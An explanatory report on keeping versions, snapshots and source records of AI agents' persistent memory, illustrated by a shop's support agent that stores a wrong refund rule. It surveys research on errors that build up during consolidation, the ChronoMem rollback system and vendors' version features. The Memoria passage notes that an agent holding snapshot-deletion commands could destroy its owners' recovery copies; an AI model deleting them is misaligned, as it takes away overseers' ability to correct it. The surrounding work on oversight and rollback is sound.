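# Versioning, provenance and rollback of persistent agent memory

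## Agent memory and the errors that build up in it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system and reading what they return. Developers have usually built agents to finish a task and then reset, keeping nothing for the next one, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works. Agent memory is information that an agent stores outside the model's weights and reads again in later sessions. It lets a coding agent remember how a project runs its tests, or a support agent remember what a customer complained about last month. Memory saves repeated work, but one wrong entry can affect answers and actions for months, and the agent may build further memories on that entry before anyone notices.

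### Where an agent keeps what it remembers

An agent holds information in its model's weights, its context window and its memory. The weights are the numbers that training sets. They carry the model's general knowledge and typically stay fixed after release, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in another survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. The context window is the text the model reads while it works, including the current conversation, and it is lost when the session ends. Memory lasts beyond the session but is as easy to change as a conversation. Most of it is plain text, so a person can open it and correct a sentence, whereas nobody can reliably find and delete one false belief in a model's weights. A mistake in memory therefore looks easy to fix at first.

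The simplest memory is a text file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context window and loads two kinds of file. People write the first kind, which holds instructions and rules. The agent writes the second, which records build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences. This "auto memory" is on by default, and the agent reads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it at the start of every session. The model can deviate from both kinds of file, and if two instructions conflict, it may follow either one.

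An agent with a larger memory has to search it for relevant entries. In a common design, the agent keeps its entries in a database and searches them by meaning. A second model, a text encoder, turns each entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new task arrives, the agent encodes it the same way, ranks the entries by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors) and copies the top few into its context window. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that each read between one and four entries per task. Ranking by cosine similarity doesn't check whether an entry is true, and it ignores age unless the designer adds it. A summary from months ago can therefore override fresh evidence, a danger that Ding and colleagues single out.

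A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. The agent can follow a chain of links, such as from a customer to the printer they bought to its two-year warranty, and a developer can change one link and leave the rest alone. Stored procedures, which Anthropic calls skills, hold steps instead of facts. Their risk is that an agent can derive a procedure from one success and reuse it in a situation that it no longer fits.

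A write is any operation that adds, changes or deletes a stored memory. Some writes record what happened, such as the transcript of a finished task, and others record what the agent concluded from it. Transcripts soon outgrow what a model can read at once, so many systems use consolidation, in which the LLM merges or summarises several memories into fewer. A derived memory is a summary, profile or procedure that the agent makes from earlier memories. The agent may derive more memories from it without going back to the original records.

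### How slow errors arise

A slow error is a mistake that enters or grows in memory gradually and is noticed only after long use. It can start with a customer's false statement or a document the agent misread. It can also start in consolidation, even when every input is correct.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested that last case in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They took 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract pattern-finding on coloured grids, all of which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved without any memory. The model then distilled lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles and tried them again with the lessons in its context. When it consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. When it updated its memory after each puzzle, as an agent in daily use would, accuracy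 fell to 52.6% by the tenth round, the equivalent of ten puzzles out of nineteen. (The abstract gives 54% as the share that GPT-5.4 failed. The body gives 54% as the share it still solved and puts the failures at about 46%, which fits the data.)

Because nineteen puzzles is a small sample, the researchers also ran the whole procedure ten times on 33 tasks that the model could solve without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one pass through the tasks and 38.5% after ten passes. The number of tasks that the model solved in at least one of the ten runs fell from 33 to 22 and then to 20. Choosing tasks that the model could already solve biases the comparison somewhat in favor of no memory, since a fresh set of runs without memory might also have missed a few. This bias does not affect the drop between the first and tenth passes, which accounts for 16.6 of the 20 percentage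 points lost in average accuracy.

Which part of the update does the damage? To find out, the researchers fed the model the same batches in the same order and restricted what the update step could see or do. After 400 steps GPT-5.4 reached these accuracies:

| What the update step could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons in place (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
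| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No consolidation: keep the raw records | 76.6% |

The two add-only rows differ only in whether the model could see its earlier lessons while writing new ones, and seeing them lowered the score by 20 points. A small early mistake grows this way, because the model reads a slightly wrong lesson and writes the next one to agree with it. Editing in place did about as much harm, since banning edits while still allowing deletion recovered 20.8 points. Editing also makes the memory harder to repair later, because it overwrites the earlier wording. Zhang and colleagues read the faulty lessons and found that the model had merged tasks that did not belong together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. After a run of near-identical tasks, it had also learned their surface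 features instead of the method.

The table comes from puzzle runs in which the model had to consolidate at every step. In a second test, four recent models running inside a general-purpose coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete their own memories. All four improved at first and then declined. By step 400, GPT-5.5 scored 68% against 78% with no memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 18% against 28%, and GLM 5.2 was back at its original 22%. Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain, at 48% against 40%. When agents could choose between keeping raw records and consolidating them, they mostly kept the records, and they generally did better than agents that had to consolidate. The researchers do not present this as a lasting solution, because raw histories grow without limit. None of these experiments tested an agent that stores facts about customers, so the rates do not carry over to one.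 The mechanism probably does, because it requires only that a model see its old summaries while writing new ones.

Errors in an agent's memory then spread as the agent uses it. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output closely resembles the stored output, including its mistakes, and that storing the new output passes those mistakes on to later tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o mini answered 13.0% of questions about health records correctly when it stored everything it did, compared with 16.9% when it had a fixed memory of 100 records.

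*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a longer loop. A wrong rule steers the agent's actions, the transcript of those actions goes into memory, and the agent can infer the same wrong rule again when it later draws lessons from its transcripts. Deleting the original rule leaves the transcripts, and any rules the agent has since inferred from them, unchanged. The evidence for the full loop is weaker than the evidence for its parts, because the paper reports associations between earlier and later rules, which are consistent with the loop but do not prove it.

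### Learning from release, and failures that allow no second try

A prominent argument about how to release AI safely depends on being able to correct errors late. The argument is for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps so that developers can correct the faults they see in use before taking the next step. OpenAI argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that if powerful AI arrived in one jump, people could prepare only by treating today's weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI says it first held back its language model GPT-2 on that view. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On that expectation, people learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, so release helps safety.

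OpenAI restated the case for rollback in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), after an internal model behaved in ways its tests had missed. The company says that because access was limited and monitored, it could pause the model, build new tests from the failures, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access. It concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and "the ability to pause or roll back when needed".

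A developer can roll back a model by switching users to last month's version, but agent memory is stored outside the model, so the switch doesn't change it. Different models can also use the same memory. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote a memory, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept updating it, and three Qwen models from another developer then worked from the result. All three performed worse as the updates went on. A company that withdraws a faulty model may therefore leave its replacement working from the faulty model's notes.

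The opposing claim is that some failures allow no second try. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would be lethal by default, makes this claim in *AGI Ruin*, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site. He says human science could solve the problem of aligning such a system with human wishes if it had a hundred years and "unlimited retries". But he argues that people will face the problem on a "first critical try", meaning one whose failure is likely to prevent any further attempt.

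Critics answered that this underrates ordinary trial and error. The discussion under Yudkowsky's 2026 restatement, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness Upon ASI*, collects several of the replies, including those of Paul Christiano, who expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments, and Joe Carlsmith, who notes that people still learn from failures that do not end the world. Yudkowsky's defenders reply there that he never denied this, and that the question is whether people learn enough beforehand. So the two camps disagree about how much of what people learn from failures in weaker systems still holds for the dangerous one.

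A wrong entry in a support agent's memory is not a critical try, but the dispute is relevant to memory in another way. One commenter in the same discussion treats the problem as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast its controllers can correct it. The commenter's example is the space probe Mars Observer, in which vapour accumulated for eleven months without any sensor registering a problem. Such a fault can be corrected on its first day, but it becomes uncorrectable if it goes unnoticed for too long.

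### What late correction requires

In an invented example, a shop's support agent stores the memory "refunds within 60 days" on 3 March, but the shop's actual limit is 30 days. By 2 June the agent has written 900 more memories. Twelve of them derive from the error: one summary, seven memories based on that summary, and four based directly on the wrong claim. The other 888 are unrelated to it. Over the same period the agent has wrongly granted 40 refunds to customers who asked between day 31 and day 60.

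This could last thirteen weeks because few customers would have cause to question it. A customer who asks on day 10 gets the same answer under either rule, and so does one who asks on day 90. The 40 customers who received money they were not owed have no reason to complain.

To put things right on 2 June, the shop has to meet four conditions. Each comes from asking what would stay wrong without it.

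1. Someone, or some automatic check, notices the error. Until then the agent goes on granting refunds and deriving memories, and every later condition becomes harder to meet.
2. The shop traces the error to its source. A supervisor who sees one bad refund and corrects only that conversation leaves the entry of 3 March in place to cause the next. The tracing has to run forwards too, from that entry to the twelve memories that came from it, some of which may never mention the number 60. For that the shop needs a record of what came from what, such as a lineage graph, which links each memory to its sources.
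3. The shop repairs the memory without losing what is right. If one of the twelve survives, the agent can act on it or write it into a new summary; if the shop instead restores a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole memory, from 2 March, the 888 sound memories go as well. Chen and colleagues observe that one working path is enough to prove an attack on an agent's memory, whereas recovery has to cover the places where the bad influence could become active again. Among the works they reviewed, they found little evidence on repairing derived memories.
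4. The shop can undo the effects outside the memory, or bear them. A perfect repair leaves 40 refunds paid. The shop may ask for the money back or write it off, and either way it carries on. A hospital whose agent had stored a wrong dose for thirteen weeks could meet the first three conditions in full and still have patients whom no correction would help.

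## Keeping every version of the memory and restoring an earlier one

Software teams have long faced a problem like the shop's. Someone adds a faulty line to a program, and colleagues build on it for weeks before anyone notices. Programmers therefore keep their source code under version control, usually with a program called git. Git saves each set of changes as a commit, with its author, date and a short message, and can return the code to any earlier commit. Several researchers and companies now treat agent memory the same way, keeping every version so that they can go back to one from before an error.

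### Why restoring can beat repairing

The best argument for this position is that memories derived from an error are always stored after it. The shop's agent stored its wrong refund rule on 3 March, so a snapshot from 2 March contains neither the rule nor anything derived from it. Restoring that snapshot removes the rule and its twelve descendants in one step, and nobody has to find them. A team that repairs memories selectively needs to know which memory came from which, whereas a team that restores a snapshot needs only a date before the error. The date does have to be right, because if the agent had already stored something else from the same bad source on 1 March, that memory would survive.

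Restoring also doesn't depend on a model's judgement. An agent that cleans up its own memory uses the same process that damaged the memory, whereas loading a saved copy gives the same result every time. If the restore turns out to be a mistake, a team that kept the newer version can return to it.

Old versions of a memory also serve as evidence. Infantado and Leroux (2026), in *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, argue that silent overwriting makes it hard to tell what changed, who changed it, what supported the change and whether later work relied on the old text. The paper is an Internet-Draft, which is a work in progress and not a standard, but it defines the parts of a version history more carefully than most product pages do.

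### What a version history consists of

The write log is an append-only record of every write, with its time and origin. The shop's log would have a line for 3 March recording that the agent added "refunds within 60 days" during a particular conversation, followed by 900 more lines up to 2 June. Corrections are added as new lines, leaving the old ones unchanged. Infantado and Leroux call such a record an event ledger and distinguish it from the history of a single memory because it also covers events that change no memory's text, such as a refused access request or rebuilding a search index.

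In principle, a program can restore any earlier version from the log alone by starting with an empty memory and replaying the writes up to that moment. Replaying takes longer as the log grows, so systems also save snapshots of the result. A pointer, which Git and some memory systems call HEAD, marks the version the agent currently reads. Moving the pointer back to 2 March changes what the agent remembers without necessarily deleting anything, because the system can keep the later versions where people can inspect them but the agent can't.

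A memory diff lists what changed between two versions. For the versions from 2 March and 2 June, it would list 901 added memories. A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each would need two and a half hours, and might still miss a summary noting that a customer's refund request "came in time". Memory is harder to review than code partly because tests can show whether a change broke a program, but can catch a wrong refund rule only if somebody has written the right one down elsewhere.

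Infantado and Leroux treat the text of a memory as authoritative and everything that helps an agent find it as derived and rebuildable, including the lists of numbers that a text encoder produces. After a restore, the system has to update the search index to match the restored text. Otherwise, the agent may still find memories that the restore was supposed to remove.

### One history for each entry, or one for the whole memory

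Developers who keep versions have to choose what each version covers. Some systems keep a separate history for every entry, so that a person can return one memory to its earlier wording and leave the rest alone. This works well for an isolated mistake, such as a mistyped address. Other systems version the memory as a whole. For the shop on 2 June, the choice looks like this:

| What the shop does | Wrong memories left | Sound memories lost |
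|---|---|---|
| Removes the refund rule through that entry's own history | 12 | 0 |
| Restores the whole memory to 2 March | 0 | 888 |

The loss in the second row depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. The agent wrote its 900 later memories over 91 days, about ten a day. If a supervisor had noticed the error on 4 March, restoring the snapshot would have lost about ten sound memories, which someone could have retyped. Restoring it on 2 June loses 888, or 68 for each wrong memory it removes. Restoring the whole memory therefore loses little when people notice an error quickly, but slow errors are by definition the ones they notice late.

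Restoring an earlier version can also introduce errors. If a customer moved house in April and the agent replaced the old address, restoring the 2 March version brings the old address back, and the agent will use it.

In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) nevertheless favour versions of the whole memory. Restoring entries one at a time can combine March's version of one fact with June's version of another, which the memory never contained together. A task such as summarising everything that has happened so far needs a consistent state from a single time. If the shop keeps its June version, it can also copy the 888 sound memories back after the restore, provided that someone can tell them from the 13 wrong ones. The version history doesn't show which are which, because it records when each memory appeared but not what the agent made it from.

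### How ChronoMem saves and restores a memory

ChronoMem is a layer that Su and colleagues added to the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's open-source toolkit for building agents. It sits between the agent and its long-term memory and makes a new version of the whole memory at every write.

When a user mentions having moved to New York, for example, ChronoMem appends that event to the write log with a sequence number and a time. It then saves a snapshot, stores a short description of the change and moves the pointer to the new version. All of this happens in one database transaction, which means that either every step takes effect or none does, so a crash halfway cannot leave a version without its snapshot. For a version v whose last event is number t, the snapshot is

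S(v) = snap(e₁, e₂, …, eₜ)

where e₁ to eₜ are the events in the log so far and snap saves the complete memory that they produce. Suppose the shop's agent had made 500 writes by the evening of 2 March. The wrong refund rule is then event 501, the last good version is snap(e₁, …, e₅₀₀), and by 2 June the agent reads version 1,401.

Full snapshots take space. If each write adds one entry and ChronoMem saves every snapshot in full, the 1,401 versions contain a total of 982,101 copies of entries (1 + 2 + … + 1,401). Su and colleagues accept this in exchange for a fast restore that doesn't replay the log. They announce an analysis of the system's overhead but report no figures for storage or speed. Git avoids most of the repetition by storing an unchanged file only once.

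The unusual part of ChronoMem is that a person can ask for a restore in ordinary words. Each version has a description with four fields: what the write added, changed or removed, a one-line summary, the type of operation, and labels such as the session number and the time. Given a request such as "undo what you learned about refunds", ChronoMem searches these descriptions and leaves the snapshots closed, so the search takes no longer when the memory is large. It runs two searches in parallel, one for matching words and one for similar meaning, and combines the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

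score(v) = 1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

The constant 60, a common choice, keeps a single first place from dominating. A version that comes first by words and fourth by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/64, or 0.0320. A version that comes second in both scores 2/62, or 0.0323, and wins. A further model, the reranker, then compares the request with the best candidates more closely and picks one. (In the tests it was Cohere's Rerank 3.5.)

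The remaining steps don't involve a model. ChronoMem loads the chosen snapshot, replaces the current memory with it, moves the pointer and deletes the later versions, again in one transaction. If the agent also uses an outside search index, ChronoMem updates it afterwards on a best-effort basis, so a failed update could leave the index out of sync for a while. A developer who knows the version's identifier can skip the search and restore it directly.

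Deleting the later versions gives up one of the main advantages of version control, because a team that restores too far back cannot simply return to where it was. Su and colleagues describe the write log as append-only, so it may still hold the later events, but they describe no operation that rebuilds the deleted versions from the log. They compare the behaviour to a "reset" in git and leave branches, which would let old and new versions exist side by side, to future work.

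### How well ChronoMem performed

Su and colleagues adapted two existing tests of long-term memory. LoCoMo consists of very long conversations spread over many sessions. MemoryAgentBench feeds an agent information bit by bit and then questions it. In the adapted tests, the agent takes in the whole stream, receives an undo request, restores an earlier version of its memory, and then answers a question or writes a summary as if nothing after that version had happened.

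The researchers first measured how often the system picked the version that the request meant:

| Search method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words only | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Similar meaning only | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Both, combined | 12.0% | 24.3% |
| Both, plus the reranker (ChronoMem) | 20.5% | 33.4% |

The last figure is uncertain because Su and colleagues give 33.4% in their table but 39.4% in their text. The share of requests with the right version among the first five candidates also differs, at 60.2% in the table and 65.2% in the text. On LoCoMo, that share is 38.9% in both.

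On either figure, a supervisor who typed an undo request and trusted the result would get the wrong version most of the time, about four times in five on LoCoMo. Some misses are close, and the chosen version was within two steps of the right one in 31.2% of LoCoMo requests and 58.0% of MemoryAgentBench requests. But even a close miss can leave the bad memory in place. In the shop's case, restoring version 498 would lose two sound memories, which hardly matters, but restoring version 502 would keep the refund rule. Since the restore also deletes everything after the chosen version, a person should confirm the choice first.

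The requests were artificial, which could make the scores too low or too high. The researchers filled in templates such as "go back to when [something] was true", had a model paraphrase them, and discarded any that didn't point to a single version. They also banned dates and version numbers. A real supervisor might know that the trouble began in early March and would say so, which makes the search easier. Another might say only that the agent has been "off lately", which makes it nearly impossible. (How a team works out which version was the first bad one is a separate problem, and a later section takes it up.)

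The second measurement compared ChronoMem's answers after a restore with those of three agents that imitated a restore without changing the memory. The prompt-only agent received the undo request and the question. The full-history agent had the entire record in its context window, including everything after the intended version, and was instructed to answer as if it had gone back. The retrieval-only agent looked up the stored passages closest to the question. Each cell gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, in that order. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

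| Method | LoCoMo, F1 (%) | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2.3 / 2.8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 1.2 / 0.0 |
| Full history | 19.3 / 20.6 / 13.5 | 21.3 / 24.7 / 14.9 |
| Retrieval only | 28.9 / 27.1 / 19.4 | 35.5 / 34.2 / 31.0 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 / 38.5 / 31.3 | 53.8 / 55.1 / 44.6 |

ChronoMem beat the best alternative by 7 to 12 points on LoCoMo and by 14 to 21 points on MemoryAgentBench's accurate-retrieval questions. It also did better on MemoryAgentBench's summary task, scoring 13%, 14% and 7%, against 8%, 8% and 1% with the full history. Retrieval scored lowest of the serious alternatives on that task, with 3%, 2% and 0%, because a few passages cannot cover a whole history.

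The full-history agent had everything it needed to answer and was told to ignore the rest of the history, but it still did much worse than an agent whose memory no longer contained the rest. This is the most important result for correcting errors, because it shows that telling an agent to disregard a wrong memory is a poor substitute for removing it. The prompt-only scores are less informative because they are so much lower that the model probably had little of the conversation in view.

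But all three models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and a stronger model might be far better at following an instruction to ignore later events. Su and colleagues also report no run in which the system was given the correct version, which would separate mistakes in choosing a version from mistakes made after restoring it. They list leaks of later information into the answers as something to measure when applicable, but report no figure for them. The benchmarks contain ordinary conversations with no planted error that spreads into summaries, so they test how well an agent can return to an earlier state of its memory, which is only part of correcting a slow error.

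### What developer platforms keep, and for how long

Several platforms now include version features, so developers don't have to build any of this themselves. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* covers Memory Bank, where agents on Google's hosted service keep their long-term memories. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* covers ADK, the toolkit ChronoMem is built on. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, where the company's hosted agents read and write text documents as files. OpenAI's toolkit, the Agents SDK, has two relevant guides. *Sessions* covers conversation history, and *Agent memory* covers lessons that an agent saves as files. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with memory, stores the memory in git itself.

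| Feature | What it versions | How long old versions last | What a restore leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Memory Bank | Each memory separately | 365 days by default; 48 hours once someone deletes the memory | All other memories |
| Anthropic, memory stores | Each memory separately | 30 days; longer for recent versions of existing memories | All other memories |
| Letta, memory files | All memory files together | As long as the git repository exists | The conversation history |
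| Google, ADK rewind | One session | Undone requests stay in the log | Anything shared between sessions; outside systems |
| OpenAI, SDK sessions | Nothing, but a developer can remove the last item or branch from an earlier turn | Not applicable | Memory files |
| OpenAI, sandbox memory | The agent's whole workspace, if the developer saves it | As long as the developer keeps the saved copy | Anything outside the workspace |

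The shop's error is 91 days old when someone discovers it, so the retention period in the third column determines whether the shop can still restore the correct version. Google Cloud's default of a year is ample, but deleted memories can be restored for only 48 hours, and Memory Bank can itself delete a memory during consolidation if new information seems to invalidate it. Suppose the shop's store had held the correct rule, "refunds within 30 days", when the wrong claim arrived on 3 March. If consolidation updated that entry, the correct wording would stay in its history for a year. If consolidation deleted the entry and created a new one, the correct wording would be unrecoverable from 5 March, long before any customer is likely to complain.

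Memory Bank partly makes up for this. When it builds a memory from a source, it also saves in the revision the facts it extracted before merging them with existing content, so a developer can see whether the extraction or the merge went wrong. But developers can switch revisions off for the whole store or for a single request, and any write made with revisions off leaves a gap in the history.

Anthropic keeps versions for only 30 days, except for the recent versions of memories that still exist, which it keeps longer. By 2 June, the shop's frequently edited summary might have no versions left from before 3 March, and a memory the agent deleted in March might have no versions left at all. Anthropic advises developers who need a longer history to export it. Each version records who made the change, and Anthropic says in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* that developers can use a log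 to tell which agent and session a memory came from.

Anthropic provides no dedicated restore command. A developer fetches the old version and writes its content back. This creates a new version, so the wrong text stays in the history and the restore can be undone. The developer can make the write conditional on the memory still having the content they last read, which avoids overwriting a correction someone else has just made. To take a whole store back to 2 March, the shop would have to restore the memories one by one and delete the 901 entries the agent has added since.

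One part of Anthropic's design does work like a snapshot. A process called dreaming consolidates fragmented memories and writes the result to a new store, leaving the original unchanged. The untouched original is valuable, given how much damage consolidation did in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the original after switching to the new store. An archived store cannot go back into service, but it remains as a read-only record of the memory before consolidation.

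Some features only undo steps within one session. If a user makes requests A, B and C and the developer rewinds to before B, ADK restores the session's state and files to what they were after A. The undone requests stay in the log for auditing, but the agent no longer sees them. Google warns that rewinding does not change information stored for the user or the whole application, which is where a support agent would keep a refund rule. OpenAI's equivalent removes the latest item from a conversation and is documented as a way to let someone reword a question. Both are useful for mistakes that a person catches immediately.

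OpenAI's sandbox memory lasts from one session to the next. After a session closes, a model extracts notes from the conversation, and a second pass merges them into the files that later runs read. The agent can also correct those files during a run if it finds them out of date. To reuse the memory, a developer resumes the same workspace or a saved copy of it. Restoring an earlier version of the memory therefore means resuming an older copy, which also restores every other file in it. When the raw notes exceed a set number, the merging step keeps those from the newest conversations and drops the older ones. This keeps the memory current but may remove the notes that would have shown where an old mistake began.

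Letta commits every memory edit to a git repository, with commit messages that explain each change, according to its announcement. Developers can compare and restore versions with the tools they already use, and the versions have no expiry date in git. If an agent runs only on the user's own machine, the repository is local and the user has to back it up. According to Letta's documentation, conversation history is separate from the memory files, so restoring the files leaves the old conversations searchable. If the shop's agent picked up its wrong rule from one of those conversations, it could do so again, much as in the loop that Wang and colleagues describe.

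Among the products, MatrixOrigin's open-source memory layer *Memoria* is the closest to ChronoMem. The company says it takes snapshots of the entire memory without copying unchanged data, and lets an agent try something on a branch and preview the diff before merging, but gives no test results on recovery. A shop with such a tool could restore the memory from 2 March on one branch, keep June's on another and move sound memories across. However, Memoria also gives the agent commands to restore and delete snapshots. An agent that tidies up old snapshots, whether or not it has been misled, can destroy the copy its owners would need, so snapshots are safer if only people can delete them.

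AWS lets developers set how long an agent on its Bedrock service retains context from past sessions, from 1 to 365 days, with a default of 30. Wrong entries therefore expire even if no one notices them, but so do correct ones. If a new summary repeats an error before the original entry expires, the retention period starts again for that error.

Keeping every version creates a privacy problem. A password or medical detail that an agent stored by accident stays in the history after someone deletes the memory. Anthropic lets a developer redact an old version, which erases the content but keeps the record of who changed what and when. Infantado and Leroux propose a similar "tombstone" that retains only the permitted details. A redacted version can't be restored, so a company that must honour deletion requests can't promise to recover every past state. This may partly explain the short retention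 periods.

### Restoring memory without its prompts and tools

A restored memory also has to work with the agent's current prompt and tools. *The Rollback That Couldn't*, an essay for engineers on tianpan.co, treats a deployed agent as a combination of its prompt (including standing instructions), the tools it can call, and its memory. In the opening scenario, a new prompt makes an agent invent refund amounts, so the engineers switch back to last week's prompt, and the agent gets worse. The old prompt leads it to call a tool named lookup_order, which another team renamed on Tuesday. The memory is full of summaries in the new prompt's format, which the agent now reads as instructions from the user. This combination of prompt, tools and memory has never run before, and each team finds nothing wrong with its own part because the fault is in how the parts work together.

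The same thing can happen when a team restores only the memory. In the shop's memory of 2 March, a stored procedure might call a tool that no longer exists, or a summary might use abbreviations that the June prompt doesn't explain. The text encoder may also have changed. Infantado and Leroux point out that lists of numbers from different encoders are not comparable, even when they have the same length. If the snapshot contains the original text, the system can encode it again.

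ChronoMem and git can both restore an earlier memory exactly, so the essay is too pessimistic when it says memory is the one part of an agent that cannot go back. It reasons that prompts and tool descriptions are fixed files, whereas memory accumulates like the contents of a database, and a team without a backup can only move forward to a state that resembles the past. That is true of a store without snapshots. Tools are often harder to restore than memory because they depend on services that other teams or companies run. The shop can't bring back a March tool that its supplier has retired.

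Engineers therefore often can't restore all three together, but they can easily record them together. If every snapshot includes the versions of the prompt, tool descriptions and model in use at the time, engineers can see what has changed since and adapt the old memories to those changes. They can then test the combination on a copy before moving the pointer for real customers. Where a team controls the other system, it can save both at once. The database company Neon, for instance, shows developers how to take a database snapshot whenever they save the agent's memory, so that they can restore the two to the same point. Restoring the database also discards any sound changes made to it since the snapshot.

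The essay argues from a scenario without measurements, and Su and colleagues did not vary prompts or tools in their tests, so neither shows how often a restored memory fails in this way. Delay clearly makes it more likely. At the essay's rough rates of a new prompt every day and new tool descriptions every week, the shop's memory of 2 March would return to an agent whose prompt had changed about ninety times and whose tool descriptions had changed thirteen times.

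## Recording where each stored claim came from

A version history shows the shop when its agent stored "refunds within 60 days", but not whether the agent took the number from the returns page, a customer or its own reasoning. Several research groups therefore argue that memory needs provenance, a record of where each stored claim came from and how it changed. Without provenance, they say, a list of changes is of little use for correcting errors.

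Their case is clearest on 2 June, when the shop has 901 writes to sort through. If each claim is stored with its source, the supervisor can see within a minute that a customer supplied the refund rule. She can then list the other rules the agent took from customers, which may be wrong for the same reason. She can also follow links from the refund rule to the memories derived from it, and leave the rest alone.

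### What a source record contains

Suppose a customer wrote on 3 March, "Your colleague told me I have 60 days", and the agent stored the number as the shop's rule. A full source record for that memory would look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The kind of source and the exact place in it | A customer's statement, message 7 of a chat |
| Time written | When the claim entered memory | 3 March, 14:12 |
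| Time the fact held | When the claim was true in the world | Blank, since the customer gave no dates |
| Writer | The agent and process that made the write | Support agent, during the chat |
| Parent memories | Stored memories that the agent built it from | None |
| Later uses | Memories and actions that relied on it | One summary, four other memories, and refunds |

The last two fields link the records into a lineage graph. Following the links two steps from the refund rule, through the summary, reaches all twelve memories that the rule led to.

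Few systems keep all six fields. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives each item an origin, a creation time that nobody can alter and a pointer to its evidence. A program can follow these pointers from a claim back to its source, or in reverse to find what the agent derived from the claim. It can't find the 40 refunds this way, because a refund is an action and has no entry in memory. To trace those, the shop has to log which memories the agent read before it acted.

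Even that log shows only what influenced an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes the evidence that supports a conclusion from everything that affected it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion, as the refund rule did 40 times.

The two time fields are also easy to confuse. *Time and Space* (2026) distinguishes a memory's timestamp from the period in which the fact it records was true. A memory written on 3 March might concern a rule that began in January or one that lapsed last year.

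### How summarising separates a claim from its source

Suppose the agent's summary reads "This shop is relaxed about late returns". It contains no number, date or customer, so a search for "60 days" will miss it. If the agent made the summary without recording a link and then deleted the chat, nobody can work out where the sentence came from. Zhu and Wu describe several memory products that lose lineage in this way. Memobase deletes raw messages once it has processed them, Mem0 overwrites old values, and Mastra rewrites its log of observations and keeps no trail back to the sources. (All three compete with their own system.)

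An agent also has to choose what to keep before it knows what anyone will ask. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a summary that reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences". When the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the agent no longer has the fact it needs to answer. On LoCoMo, the test of long conversations that ChronoMem also used, an agent that read only summaries got 378 of 1,540 questions wrong. In 41% of those failures, the summaries it found did not explicitly contain the answer. In another 29%, they had replaced the detail with something vaguer, such as "her home country" for Sweden.

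TierMem keeps the whole history as pages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that it never changes. Whenever a page fills up, TierMem writes summaries of it and automatically stores a link from each summary to the page. To answer a question, the agent searches the summaries first. A small model called the router then checks whether they contain enough detail. If not, the agent opens the linked pages, and searches the rest of the raw record if those don't help.

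TierMem was also tested on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. The last column covers the benchmark's questions about facts that changed.

| What the agent read | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Changed facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 67.8% | 75.6% |
| Summaries, and raw pages when the router chose them | 85.1% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| Raw pages every time | 87.3% | 80.8% | 84.6% |

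Reading raw pages on demand recovered most of the lost accuracy on LoCoMo and a little over half on LongMemEval, but none on changed facts. A summary holding an outdated value probably looks complete, so the router doesn't open the page, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. This matters for correcting errors because a wrong memory also looks complete. Zhu and colleagues report 54.1% less input than with raw pages every time, but the saving is about 46% when the router's own input is counted.

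They also tested the agent without the links. It could still search the raw pages but had no starting point, and its accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. On the questions where the agent opened raw pages, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. So links help an agent answer questions, though modestly. The test had no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether links help people correct errors.

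After opening raw pages, TierMem can write what it found into a new summary with its own links. Over three rounds of the same questions, accuracy stayed between 84.5% and 85.2% while average tokens per question fell by more than a third. By contrast, accuracy collapsed under the repeated consolidation in *Useful Memories Become Faulty*. Three rounds of identical questions are an easy test, though, because each new summary holds the answer to a question that will be asked again.

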